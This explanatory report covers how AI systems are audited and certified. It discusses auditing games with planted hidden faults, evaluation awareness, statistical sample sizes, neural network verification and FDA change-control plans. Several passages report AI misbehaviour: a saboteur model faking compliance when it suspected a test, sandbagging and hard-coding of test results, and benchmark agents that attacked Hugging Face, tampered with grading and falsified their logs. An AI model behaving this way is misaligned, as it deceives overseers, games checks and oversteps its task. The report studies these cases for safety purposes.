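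In one successful use of these tools, the agent examined a model that had learned to give Anthropic's researchers only praise and to treat everyone else normally. Ordinary questioning rarely revealed this. But when a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then posed as staff from different companies, which revealed the difference in treatment.

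Success depended heavily on how the fault got into the model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest kind of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents and had been trained to hide it only by copying discreet answers. The rate fell to 22.2 per cent on the hardest kind, which had learned its behaviour from conversations and had also been penalised for confessing. On these hardest models, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse. An assessor who had validated her tools only on the easiest models would be far too confident in them.

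The table brings the results together. Clean models are those without the planted fault.

| Audit | Faults found | Clean models wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, human teams | By 3 of 4 teams | No clean models in the game |
| Anthropic, investigating agent on the same game | In 13% of runs, or 42% when pooled | No clean models in the game |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
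| Treutlein and colleagues, researcher with agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, agent with chat only | In 35.5% of runs | No clean models in the set |
| The same agent with its best tool | In 58.0% of runs | No clean models in the set |

The evidence in the false-alarm column is weak. A method that flags half of all clean models would still flag neither of two a quarter of the time, so a result of 0 of 2 doesn't show that false alarms are rare. Taylor and colleagues likewise warn that their sample is too small to yield detection rates. A certifier needs both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, because an auditor who flagged every model would also catch every faulty one.

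### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

All these rates come from faults that researchers planted on purpose. There are reasons to expect natural faults to be either harder or easier to find, so the rates may be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's internals. An objective that developed gradually throughout training might be more diffuse and leave fewer traces. Hidden abilities may also be easier to elicit from the password-locked sandbaggers than from a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own objective.

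But Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform without reasoning about it. A model that learned to sandbag on its own might write out its plan in its chain of thought, where an auditor could read it. The people who trained the models were also trying to fool the auditors, so the test fits the case of a dishonest developer better than that of an honest one whose training went wrong.

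Scoring is also difficult because the open model behind *AuditBench* had quirks before anyone planted any, so an agent that reports a real but unplanned fault can lose the game. In a real audit, that report might be the most useful thing it produced. The games are good for comparing tools under the same conditions, but there is almost no evidence yet that a rate such as 58 per cent predicts how many natural faults an audit would catch.

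### When a model recognises the test

A fault, whether planted or natural, can stay hidden if the model behaves differently under test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In one transcript from Treutlein and colleagues, an employee in the scenario demanded that a saboteur deploy another AI model without permission. In its reasoning, the saboteur noted that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic, then asked, "Is this real or a test?" It also reasoned that refusing would look compliant if this was a test, and might earn it more freedom for real sabotage later. It refused, and an auditor who saw only the refusal would have judged that it behaved well.

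Passing a set of tests can be much weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model can recognise when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of real cases, and an assessor runs 200 tests that resemble those cases. If the model can't tell the tests from real use, it has a less than 2 per cent chance of passing all 200 without misbehaving. If it recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those, the chance rises to about 67 per cent. Running more tests of the same recognisable kind helps much less than the assessor would expect.

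*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked inside six models for signs that they recognize tests. It reports that, in all six, a probe on the model's activations could separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. AUROC is the chance that the probe rates a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result shows that the information is present somewhere in each model, but not that the model uses it, and the probe might be picking up some incidental difference, such as tidier wording in the tests.

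Models also say openly that they suspect they are being tested. The same study cites a 2026 case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an opinion on a leading model's alignment. The model had said so often that it was probably in a test that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. Declining was the right decision on that evidence, and a certifier should have the same option.

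*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for measuring whether models can recognise that they are being tested, and identifies two sources of bias in earlier work. To measure this ability, researchers need conversations from real or realistic use to compare with the tests, and these are often generated by a model. The first source of bias is the choice of that model, which accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variance in the measurements and could change how the tested models ranked. The second is the wording of the question put to the tested model, since a prompt chosen for its success with one model can do little better than chance with another. Researchers who report a figure for evaluation awareness should therefore state the prompt and the source of the comparison conversations.

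Li and colleagues' benchmark can also rate tests by how easily models detect them, which may be the more practical use for an assessor. If the home-care vendor added a chatbot that advises applicants, she could replace the most obvious test conversations with ones closely modelled on the city's records, then check whether the chatbot's behaviour changed.

### What reading the model's internals has added

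A model that recognises a test can adjust its answers, but the activations that produce those answers may still reveal that it has done so. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a misaligned system might fake good behaviour. The paper's main defences are better training and oversight of the model, and monitoring and access controls around it. It lists interpretability among the techniques that could strengthen these defences, not as a separate defence.

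The audits give some indication of how much work remains. Interpretability tools were among the key factors when Anthropic's agent played the Marks game. In the sandbagging game, probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tests, where reading transcripts had failed. But the probes also raised false alarms about models that were not sandbagging but behaved unusually, and the auditors struggled to know when to trust them.

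In *AuditBench*, tools that read or alter activations raised the agent's success on the easiest half of the document-trained models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. They lowered it by three to four points on models that had been penalised for confessing. Sometimes a tool found the right clue but the agent failed to use it. For example, one model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder brought up features about the format of programming contests, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles. Better agents might use more of these clues with the same tools.

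For now, then, activations can tell an assessor where to look, but she still needs behaviour to confirm what she finds there.

### An outside inquiry into what OpenAI's agents wanted

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. Some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had planted this behaviour. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated what these agents were trying to achieve in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's premises.

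The evidence came mainly from two sources. One was a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged on an improvised message board. The other was about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

The evidence is against the obvious explanation that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Many of them had tasks that were accidentally impossible because the specified weakness could not be exploited. But within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so they already had the answers. According to their messages and reasoning, they were worried about the scorer, which they expected to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never built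 that check.

From the evening of 9 July until the attack began on the 11th, most of the activity on the board was aimed at getting round this imagined check. Agents tried to replace the target software with a version they could break into, alter their logs, or tamper with the grading. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. METR concludes that the main motive seems to have been to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined in anyway. They were pursuing a passing score rather than the skill OpenAI wanted the score to measure.

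A chain of thought can leave out what drove an answer, but METR's conclusion depends on more than the agents' stated reasons. The messages, the experiments and their timing all support it. The main weakness is that the transcripts may be inaccurate. The agents had researched how to falsify them, and about 7 per cent of those that METR evaluated contained commands other than the ones the agents had run. All the falsification that METR saw was on a small scale.

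The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. Their data sets missed a small part of the relevant activity. The inquiry covered little outside 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research notes that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May and that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but both lay outside the agreed scope. METR also did not check OpenAI's separate report.

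OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's account, but METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions, except in the cases it marks. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also admits that, while drafting and editing, it kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. It says it stands by its conclusions.

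## Deciding pass or fail, and what test results cannot establish

The assessor now has to decide whether her results justify a certificate. She examined only samples, and a poor system can do well on a sample by luck. Assessors usually accept a 5 per cent risk of this. The amount of evidence needed to meet that limit depends mostly on how rare the failures are supposed to be.

### How many clean cases a claim needs

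Suppose the home-care vendor adds a chatbot that advises applicants, and claims that it gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1 per cent of conversations. The assessor reads *n* conversations, drawn at random, and finds no dangerous advice. If the true failure rate is *p*, one conversation is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent conversations are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. She looks for the failure rate at which that probability drops to 5 per cent:

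(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

With any higher failure rate, a run of *n* clean conversations would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. This *p* is therefore the 95 per cent upper bound. Solving for *n* instead gives the size of the test:

| Claimed failure rate | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 |

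The required test length is roughly 3 divided by the claimed rate, so claiming a rate ten times lower requires a test about ten times as long.

The 5 per cent is the maximum chance that a chatbot that doesn't meet the claim will pass. The share of certificates that are false, meaning they went to such chatbots, is a different figure because it also depends on who applies. Suppose 100 chatbots take a test that passes 90 per cent of those that meet the claim (good ones) and 5 per cent of those that don't (bad ones). If 90 are good, an average of 81 good ones and 0.5 bad ones pass, so hardly any certificates are false. If only 10 are good, an average of 9 good ones and 4.5 bad ones pass, so about a third of the certificates are false.

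A test that allows no failures can also reject good systems. A chatbot that fails in 0.5 per cent of conversations, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 conversations without a failure.

### Failures, related cases and the wrong cases

If the assessor finds failures, she can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the *p* at which the chance of seeing that many failures or fewer is 5 per cent. To support "below 1 per cent" she needs 473 cases if one of them fails and 628 if two do. One failure in 299 supports only "below 1.6 per cent".

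She has to fix the number of cases beforehand. If she found one failure in 299 conversations, she could read another 174 and pass the chatbot if they contained no failures, on the grounds that the total was one failure in 473. A chatbot with a failure rate of exactly 1 per cent would then have two ways to pass, and its chance of passing would rise from 5 to about 7.6 per cent.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose she writes 30 questions and puts each one to the chatbot in ten different wordings. If the chatbot always gets all ten wordings of a question right or all ten wrong, she has in effect 30 cases, not 300, and a test with no failures supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 9.5 per cent. With real wordings, the effective number of cases would probably be between 30 and 300.

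No formula can correct for drawing test cases from the wrong place. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) studies models that state their confidence and pass a question on when it falls below a threshold. The thresholds were meant to limit errors to 20 per cent of answered questions. When thresholds set on ARC, a collection of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI games, were applied to TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, all five models exceeded that limit. Qwen2.5-14B had an error rate of 21.3 per cent, and the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had one of 49.6 per cent. The home-care assessor would run the same risk if she tested the chatbot on questions written by caseworkers and then certified it for applicants.

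### Several tests and several attempts

The city wants a certificate only if the ranking passes on intelligibility, adaptability and alignment of objectives. If each test has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing a ranking that falls short, the risk of a false certificate is also at most 5 per cent, not the 15 per cent obtained by adding the three risks. A certificate is false only if at least one property falls short, say adaptability. To be certified, the ranking must still pass the adaptability test, and the chance of that is at most 5 per cent. Requiring it to pass the other tests as well can only lower the risk. The same argument applies to the four tests the city actually has, since alignment has two parts.

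Requiring a system to pass every test makes good systems more likely to fail. A good system with a 90 per cent chance of passing each of three independent tests has only a 73 per cent chance of passing all three.

Repeated attempts have the opposite effect, because the vendor needs only one success. If a system has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing a test, its chance of passing at least one of three independent attempts is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses a similar problem, choosing among *L* candidate settings for a model. The remedy is to divide the permitted risk by *L*, so the bound after *n* clean cases becomes 1 − (0.05/*L*)^(1/*n*). With three attempts, each needs 408 clean cases instead of 299. The correction works only if the certifier knows about every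 attempt, including any with a more lenient certifier.

If each test changes only one thing, a system can pass them all and still fail when two things change together. *CAGE* (2026) proves this for agents that act on information from other software, where both a number and a category may be wrong. Suppose an agent may pay bills of up to $100 from ordinary suppliers and up to $80 from new ones, and the amount it reads may be $10 too low. It reads a bill as $75 from an ordinary supplier. If only the amount is wrong, it pays $85, within the $100 limit. If only the category is wrong, it pays $75, within the $80 limit. If both are wrong, it pays $85 to a new supplier and exceeds the $80 limit. Similarly, caseworkers might understand the home-care ranking in an ordinary month, and the ranking might still work during a surge of people leaving hospital, but caseworkers might not understand it during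 the surge. The assessor should run some of the quiz on files from the surge test.

### The verdict on the home-care ranking

In the small trial described earlier, caseworkers with the explanation screen got 74 per cent of their predictions right. Suppose the vendor then redesigned the screen, and the city had agreed in advance to two attempts with a 2.5 per cent risk each. The other tests use 5 per cent. To pass, the whole range of plausible values has to meet the threshold. These are the invented results:

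| Claim | Threshold | Result | Bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility | At least 80% right | 860 of 1,000 answers (86%) | At least 82% | Pass |
| Adaptability | Error rises by at most 10% | 9.1% | At most 10.5% | Not shown |
| Adequacy of the objective | At least 80% overlap between need and cost | 700 of 1,000 people (70%) | At most 72% | Fail |
| Pursuit, under test | At least 60 of the 100 costliest found | 70 | At least 61 | Pass |
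| Pursuit, in live use | At least 99% of scores match the sealed copy | 500 of 500 | At least 99.4% | Pass |

The bound on intelligibility accounts for the similarity between answers from the same caseworker. The adaptability result comes from 5,000 old files, including 1,000 from people just out of hospital, and assumes that the prediction errors vary about as much as their average size. The measured rise is within the limit, but a true rise of 10.5 per cent could easily have produced it. To determine whether the true rise is within the limit at the same rate of error, the assessor would need more than 12,000 files, which is over a year's applications.

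The adequacy result uses the year in which nurses assessed everybody. The planned sample would have been too small. If it had shown the same 70 per cent overlap, 35 out of 50, a target with a true overlap of 80 per cent could have produced a result that low by chance about 6 per cent of the time. The full year's data leave little doubt that the true overlap is below 80 per cent.

The ranking therefore gets no certificate. "Fail" and "not shown" call for different remedies. Testing on more files might support the adaptability claim, but testing cannot make cost a better measure of need, so the vendor has to change the target.

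An average would have hidden this. Dividing each result by its threshold (for adaptability, the threshold by the result) and leaving out the live check gives 1.08 for intelligibility, 1.10 for adaptability, 0.88 for adequacy and 1.17 for pursuit under test. The average is 1.05, so the vendor could advertise that its software achieves 105 per cent of the city's standard. An average lets a surplus on one property offset a shortfall on another, but a clear explanation screen doesn't help the woman with dementia who doesn't get a place. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes the related point that, because a safety claim has to rule out failures, the 0.1 per cent of cases a system got wrong are more informative than its score of 99.9 per cent.

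The assessor could offer a narrower certificate for intelligibility and pursuit, but should print the adequacy result next to those two results. Otherwise a buyer may read "pursues its objective" and never learn that the objective is wrong.

### What a proof covers

However many cases the assessor samples, she may miss a rare failure. Formal verification can rule that out, within limits, by proving that a network meets a stated condition for every input in a stated region. For example, the vendor might want to prove that, for all possible application forms, reporting an extra fall never lowers an applicant's score. A form with 30 fields and ten possible answers in each has 10³⁰ versions, far too many to test one by one.

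*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains the two main approaches. The first is constraint solving. A program writes the network as a set of equations and inequalities, adds the opposite of the condition, and searches for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample, here a form on which an extra fall lowers the score. If the program shows that no solution exists, it has proved the condition. This is difficult because, in a common design, each neuron (a small unit of calculation) passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so the solver may have to consider both cases for every neuron. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance.

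The other approach is bounding. The program starts with the range of each input and works out a range that must contain each later value. Suppose *x*₁ and *x*₂ both lie between −1 and 1. The network calculates *y*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, then adds them to get *z*. The crudest method finds that *y*₁ and *y*₂ both lie between −2 and 2, and concludes that *z* lies between −4 and 4. But *z* equals 2*x*₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. If the condition is that *z* stays below 3, the crude method can't decide, while a method that keeps track of how *y*₁ and *y*₂ are related proves it. Both methods give bounds that contain every possible value, so neither proves anything false. When the bounds are too loose, the program can split the region or fix some of the switches and try again on each part, a procedure called branch and bound.

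### How large a network the tools can handle

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on seven tools that tackled problems like these. The networks varied enormously in size:

| Network | Adjustable values | What the tools had to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | Ten conditions on its advice, over ranges of five inputs |
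| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if every pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same after small changes to between one pixel and all the pixels |

A tool's place in the competition doesn't mean that it solved the problem. Network size is also a poor guide to difficulty, because a change to one input pixel of a huge network can be easier to analyse than a change to every input pixel of a small transformer. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples for 1,082.

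The tools also make mistakes. Under the strict scoring rule, the organisers counted 62 wrong or unsupported answers, 55 of them from SobolBox, a tool that samples inputs and doesn't claim that its "proofs" are sound. The total rose to 495 when they accepted counterexamples that broke the condition to within a tolerance of one millionth. They had found that some counterexamples worked on one computer but not on another because the machines rounded numbers differently. An assessor who relies on a proof should therefore check which arithmetic it covers and rerun it with a second tool.

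Work from 2026 has raised the limits somewhat. A large network's bounds may not fit in the memory of one graphics processor, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the work over two. One of their methods cut peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks without changing the bounds. They used it to complete a proof for an image classifier from the 2024 competition. Another method halved the memory, but its bounds became very loose on deeper networks.

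Transformers, the design behind language models, are harder to verify because each piece of the input affects how much weight the network gives to every other piece. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, found the tightest possible bound on these weights when the verifier knows only a separate range for each of the scores that determine them. On small networks that tell a handwritten 0 from a 1, the bound raised the share of images with a proof from 20.3 to 77.8 per cent. For networks that recognise all ten digits, with the same amount of change to the images, the share rose only from 0.1 to 1.2 per cent.

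*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a proof at the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The proof covers one skill, closing quotation marks, on a declared set of prompts, and the paper records a counterexample from outside that set. The proof applies to a component that the researchers built, not the mechanism the original model had learned. This work is far from proving how a current commercial model behaves in conversation.

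### Writing down what to prove

Even a verifier with unlimited computing power would need its user to supply a description of the system, a description of the environment and a precise condition to check. The last two are often the hardest to supply. For a car that has to brake for pedestrians, nobody can write a formula that defines which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, and a model of the street has to allow for people who run, fall over or push a bicycle. If the model allows every conceivable movement, a crash is always possible and the verifier reports faults that don't matter. A model that allows too few movements leaves out things that can happen on a real street, so the proof doesn't cover them. One way to avoid defining a pedestrian in pixels is to state the condition for the whole car, such as a minimum distance from any object, and derive from it what the camera software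 has to achieve.

A partial condition can be worth proving, so *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) goes a little too far in saying that if people could define correctness precisely, "we probably would not need a neural network anymore". For example, the vendor can prove that another fall never lowers a score. But the verdict on the ranking depended on whether it puts the neediest people first, which the vendor can't prove because there is no formula for need.

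### Statistical certificates for language models

For language models, researchers mostly certify rates of failure instead. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They sample answers, have a judge label each one, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the rate of harmful answers. The interval is two-sided, with a 2.5 per cent risk of error at each end, so showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes 368 answers with none labelled harmful, rather than the 299 needed for a one-sided bound with a 5 per cent risk.

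If none of the answers is harmful, the lower end of that interval is zero, and the assessor doesn't know whether the model can fail at all. Nazeri and colleagues mainly contribute a better lower bound. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns each possible next token a probability, so all its possible answers form a tree. The probability of any branch is the product of the probabilities along it. Once a partial answer counts as harmful, so does every continuation. Their program searches the branches that the model's activations suggest are harmful, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. Unlike the upper bound, this lower bound is certain, because any harmful branches the search missed could only add to the sum.

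On one prompt for the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, the harm rate lay between about 1 in 2.4 million and 5.2 per cent. The range is wide, but the researchers generated only 1,000 tokens for each method. Because the lower end is above zero, it would be false to claim that the model never produces harmful output on this prompt. The guarantee covers only that prompt at one setting, and it depends on the judge used to identify harmful output, which in several experiments was just a list of forbidden words.

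*Lumos* (2025) certifies how often a model stays safe when a prompt comes with a randomly chosen jailbreak, a piece of text meant to get round its safeguards. The results for ten prompts again show that an average can hide large differences between prompts. For Qwen3-4B, the safe share was between 79 and 100 per cent on one prompt and between 0 and 21 per cent on another. The average range, 52 to 76 per cent, overlaps neither. For a small Llama model, one range ran from 4 to 95 per cent, which is so wide that it is almost no use to a buyer.

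Stronger guarantees take a lot of computation. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives certificates for a defence that should still detect a harmful prompt after an attacker has changed or added a limited amount of text. Certifying 50 prompts, with a million samples per prompt in every configuration, took about two weeks on eight powerful graphics processors. Each certificate has 99 per cent confidence on its own, but the paper does not claim that all 50 hold at once. If each had a full 1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one mistake would be almost 40 per cent.

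Most certificates of this size need an automated judge, and judges make mistakes. If a judge catches only 70 per cent of dangerous answers and raises no false alarms, 299 clean verdicts show that the rate of detected failures is below 1 per cent, but the true rate could be up to 1.4 per cent. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) corrects for such errors by comparing the judge with human labels. Any bias in those labels carries over to the certificate, and the paper warns against mistaking statistical validity for moral correctness.

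These certificates can also be refused, which is a good sign. In the study of stated confidence, three combinations of model and question set passed at an error limit of 20 per cent, and none passed at 10 per cent.

### Whether anyone can certify alignment in general

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment isn't a property of a model that can be verified once and for all. Großmann argues that the target is unsettled, because people disagree about values and AI may itself change them, and that systems can do harm together even if each is aligned. The claim most directly relevant to certificates is that, even with an agreed target, nobody can generally guarantee that a system will meet it in open-ended use.

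One support for this is Rice's theorem, a result from 1953. No program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Suppose somebody claims to have a checker that can always tell whether a program will ever send an insulting letter. Take any program P and write a new one that runs P to the end and then sends an insulting letter. The new program sends the letter only if P finishes, so the checker could tell whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

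*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to alignment and concludes that no verifier can certify safe behaviour over all inputs for an AI system that can run any computation. It notes that the theorem covers what a program does, which includes alignment. The theorem does not cover how a program is built, for example whether its description is under a certain length, which is easy to check.

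The theorem rules out a single checker that works for every program. Programmers can still prove things about particular programs, and they routinely do. The theorem also doesn't apply to software that always finishes and accepts a finite set of inputs, such as the home-care ranking, because a checker could in principle try every input. In practice, though, that may take too much work. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier with only black-box access may need as many queries as there are inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens.

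Großmann's second supporting argument is the limit of finite observation. However many tests a system passes, it may still misbehave on an input nobody tried, such as a date next year. Brown and colleagues proved much the same for agents that testers can't assume to be rational. Passing tests therefore can't justify a certificate that promises the system will never misbehave. The limit doesn't rule out certifying that it misbehaves in below 1 per cent of conversations like those tested, because that claim allows for rare failures on untried inputs.

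*The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that the barriers remain even if the verifier tolerates a small error rate. That may be true for a verifier that must cover the worst inputs, but it can't be true for an error rate over a fixed supply of cases, because 299 random draws bound that rate however complicated the software is.

Großmann replies more convincingly that even a small failure rate may be too high. If people use a chatbot a million times a day, "below 0.1 per cent" allows up to 1,000 failures daily. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a billion would take about three billion clean tests. Failures can also multiply if agents copy themselves or one another. For systems on that scale the objection seems right, and a sampling certificate should state how many failures its rate would permit in a year. The home-care ranking is smaller, but a 1 per cent failure rate among 10,000 applicants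 would still affect 100 people.

### When developers train towards the test

All the sample sizes above assume that the developer didn't build the system around the test cases. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 5 per cent of conversations. On 299 test cases, it fails about 15 times. The developer sees which cases failed, corrects those answers and repeats the same test. The chatbot now passes all 299 cases, which would normally support a claim that its failure rate is below 1 per cent, but its failure rate with real applicants is still close to 5 per cent. At a 5 per cent failure rate, its chance of passing 299 new cases would be about 1 in 4.6 million.

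The vendor doesn't have to cheat for this to happen. Großmann connects it with Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once people optimise for it, and cites experiments by Gao and colleagues, who trained models to score well on a learned approximation of a better quality measure. As they optimised harder, quality on the better measure first rose and then fell. Großmann also cites a 2026 experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues, in which models trained on texts describing how safety tests work refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. This suggests that material about tests can raise a score without making the model safer in use, perhaps because the model recognises the test. More refusals on a benchmark don't show whether a model has become safer or only scores better.

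### Claims that survive the argument

Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. This concession applies more widely than it may seem to, because a properly written claim always names its operating conditions. The dispute is about general-purpose systems. An assessor can certify particular behaviour of these systems in particular uses, but has no basis for certifying them simply as "aligned".

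A bounded domain lets a verifier prove properties of a system as well as test samples. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* recommends domains with a structure that a verifier can handle as a whole, such as all the sentences that fit a given grammar. If applicants could use the home-care chatbot only through a menu, the vendor could check every path through it, but the chatbot would be much less useful.

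Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can check alignment for every possible model. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) therefore propose that developers build alignment into the system's architecture and ensure that the system always stops after a finite number of steps. Guaranteed stopping removes the obstacle of Rice's theorem, but the verifier may still have 10⁹⁴ prompts to check, and somebody still has to define what counts as aligned.

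Designing a system to be provable can also reduce its performance. One method limits how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, this reduces accuracy and gives guarantees that cover only tiny changes to the input. A more ambitious proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI by Dalrymple and colleagues, combines a model of the world, a specification and a verifier to produce numerical guarantees. Großmann answers that these guarantees are only as good as the specification and the model of the world. This is true of every proof in engineering, though, and an explicit model at least gives critics something to check.

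It takes less work to leave the AI unproven and put a small, provable program in front of it. The home-care chatbot could be free to say anything, but its every action would have to pass through a gate that lets it book visits and never cancel them. An engineer can prove that the gate enforces this rule, however strange the chatbot is. The chatbot could still persuade an applicant to cancel a visit herself.

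To prevent training towards the test, the certifier can keep the cases secret, draw fresh ones for each attempt, and report only "pass" or "fail" until the decision is final. But the vendor needs to know what went wrong, so a reasonable compromise is to hand over the failed cases afterwards and never use them again. The certifier then has to keep paying for new ones. Secrecy doesn't help if a model can tell that an unfamiliar case is a test.

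Each quarter's new applicants provide fresh cases for testing the home-care ranking, and nurses can judge the needs of a sample within weeks. Only the claim about predicted costs requires waiting for a year of payment records.

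## Keeping a certificate valid when the system changes

Suppose the city accepts the narrower certificate for its home-care ranking, which covers intelligibility and pursuit of the objective. The certificate applies to the January release. In April the vendor retrains the software on newer records, and caseworkers then use a version that nobody has certified. The city wants the retraining, because the ranking would slowly get worse without new cases, but the more readily a system adapts, the sooner its certificate is out of date.

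Regulators of medical devices have the same problem. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, but AI devices are likely to change throughout their use.

### Four ways to handle change

| Approach | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
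| Freeze the system | The test results continue to describe the software in use | The software can't learn, and the world changes anyway |
| Certify again after each major change | Every version has its own evidence | It is slow and expensive |
| Approve a plan of permitted changes in advance | Expected updates can go out quickly | It can't cover changes that nobody foresaw |
| Monitor continuously, and let the certificate lapse when a validity condition fails | It can catch changes in the world as well as in the software | It needs live data, agreed limits and someone to deal with false alarms |

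A certificate can become invalid even if the software is frozen. When the invented city began to count help at night as a need, the ranking identified far fewer of the high-need applicants, although the software was unchanged. Certifying every release is hardly practical either. Nurses need ten weeks to judge 500 applicants, so a full reassessment of the April release would finish only about three weeks before the July release replaced it.

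The last two approaches work best together. A plan deals with changes that the vendor makes on purpose, and monitoring can detect the others.

### The FDA's change control plans

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is a document that a manufacturer submits with a device, setting out how it intends to change the device later. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Plans are optional. The current guidance for AI is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. Officials explained the previous version in a webinar that January, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025). Both versions recommend three parts:

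- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists each planned change. It specifies whether people or software will make the change, and whether every copy of the device will get it.
- **Modification protocol.** For each change, the manufacturer sets out how it will manage the data, retrain the model, test the result against criteria fixed in advance, and release the update.
- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together, against the device as it was before any of them.

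The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include improving accuracy by retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting the same signal from a new source, and adapting the device to a subgroup of its existing patients once more data about them is available. The device must keep its intended use. If the FDA and the manufacturer can't agree on the plan, the FDA may still authorise the device without it.

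A later change needs no new submission if the manufacturer listed it in the plan, followed the methods in the protocol and met the performance criteria. Any other change falls under the ordinary rules, which usually require a submission. A planned retraining that does not meet the performance criteria therefore falls outside the plan. Changing the plan itself also generally requires a submission.

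The webinar's example is a device that highlights possible cancers in images taken using a drug. The plan lets the manufacturer speed up detection as long as sensitivity (the share of real cancers found) and specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly left unmarked) stay above set levels. Retraining makes the processing 20 per cent faster with statistically equivalent accuracy, so the manufacturer can release the update. The manufacturer then wants to use the software with a different dose of the drug. The plan doesn't mention this change, which could affect safety, so the manufacturer has to apply again.

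The guidance also covers devices that update themselves, and the FDA suggests setting limits on what automatic updates may do. Nobody has settled how to set these limits for generative AI. In *FDA Perspective*, a presentation on mental-health devices, Guerrieri (2025) listed as open questions how specific the planned changes can be and what guardrails the plan needs.

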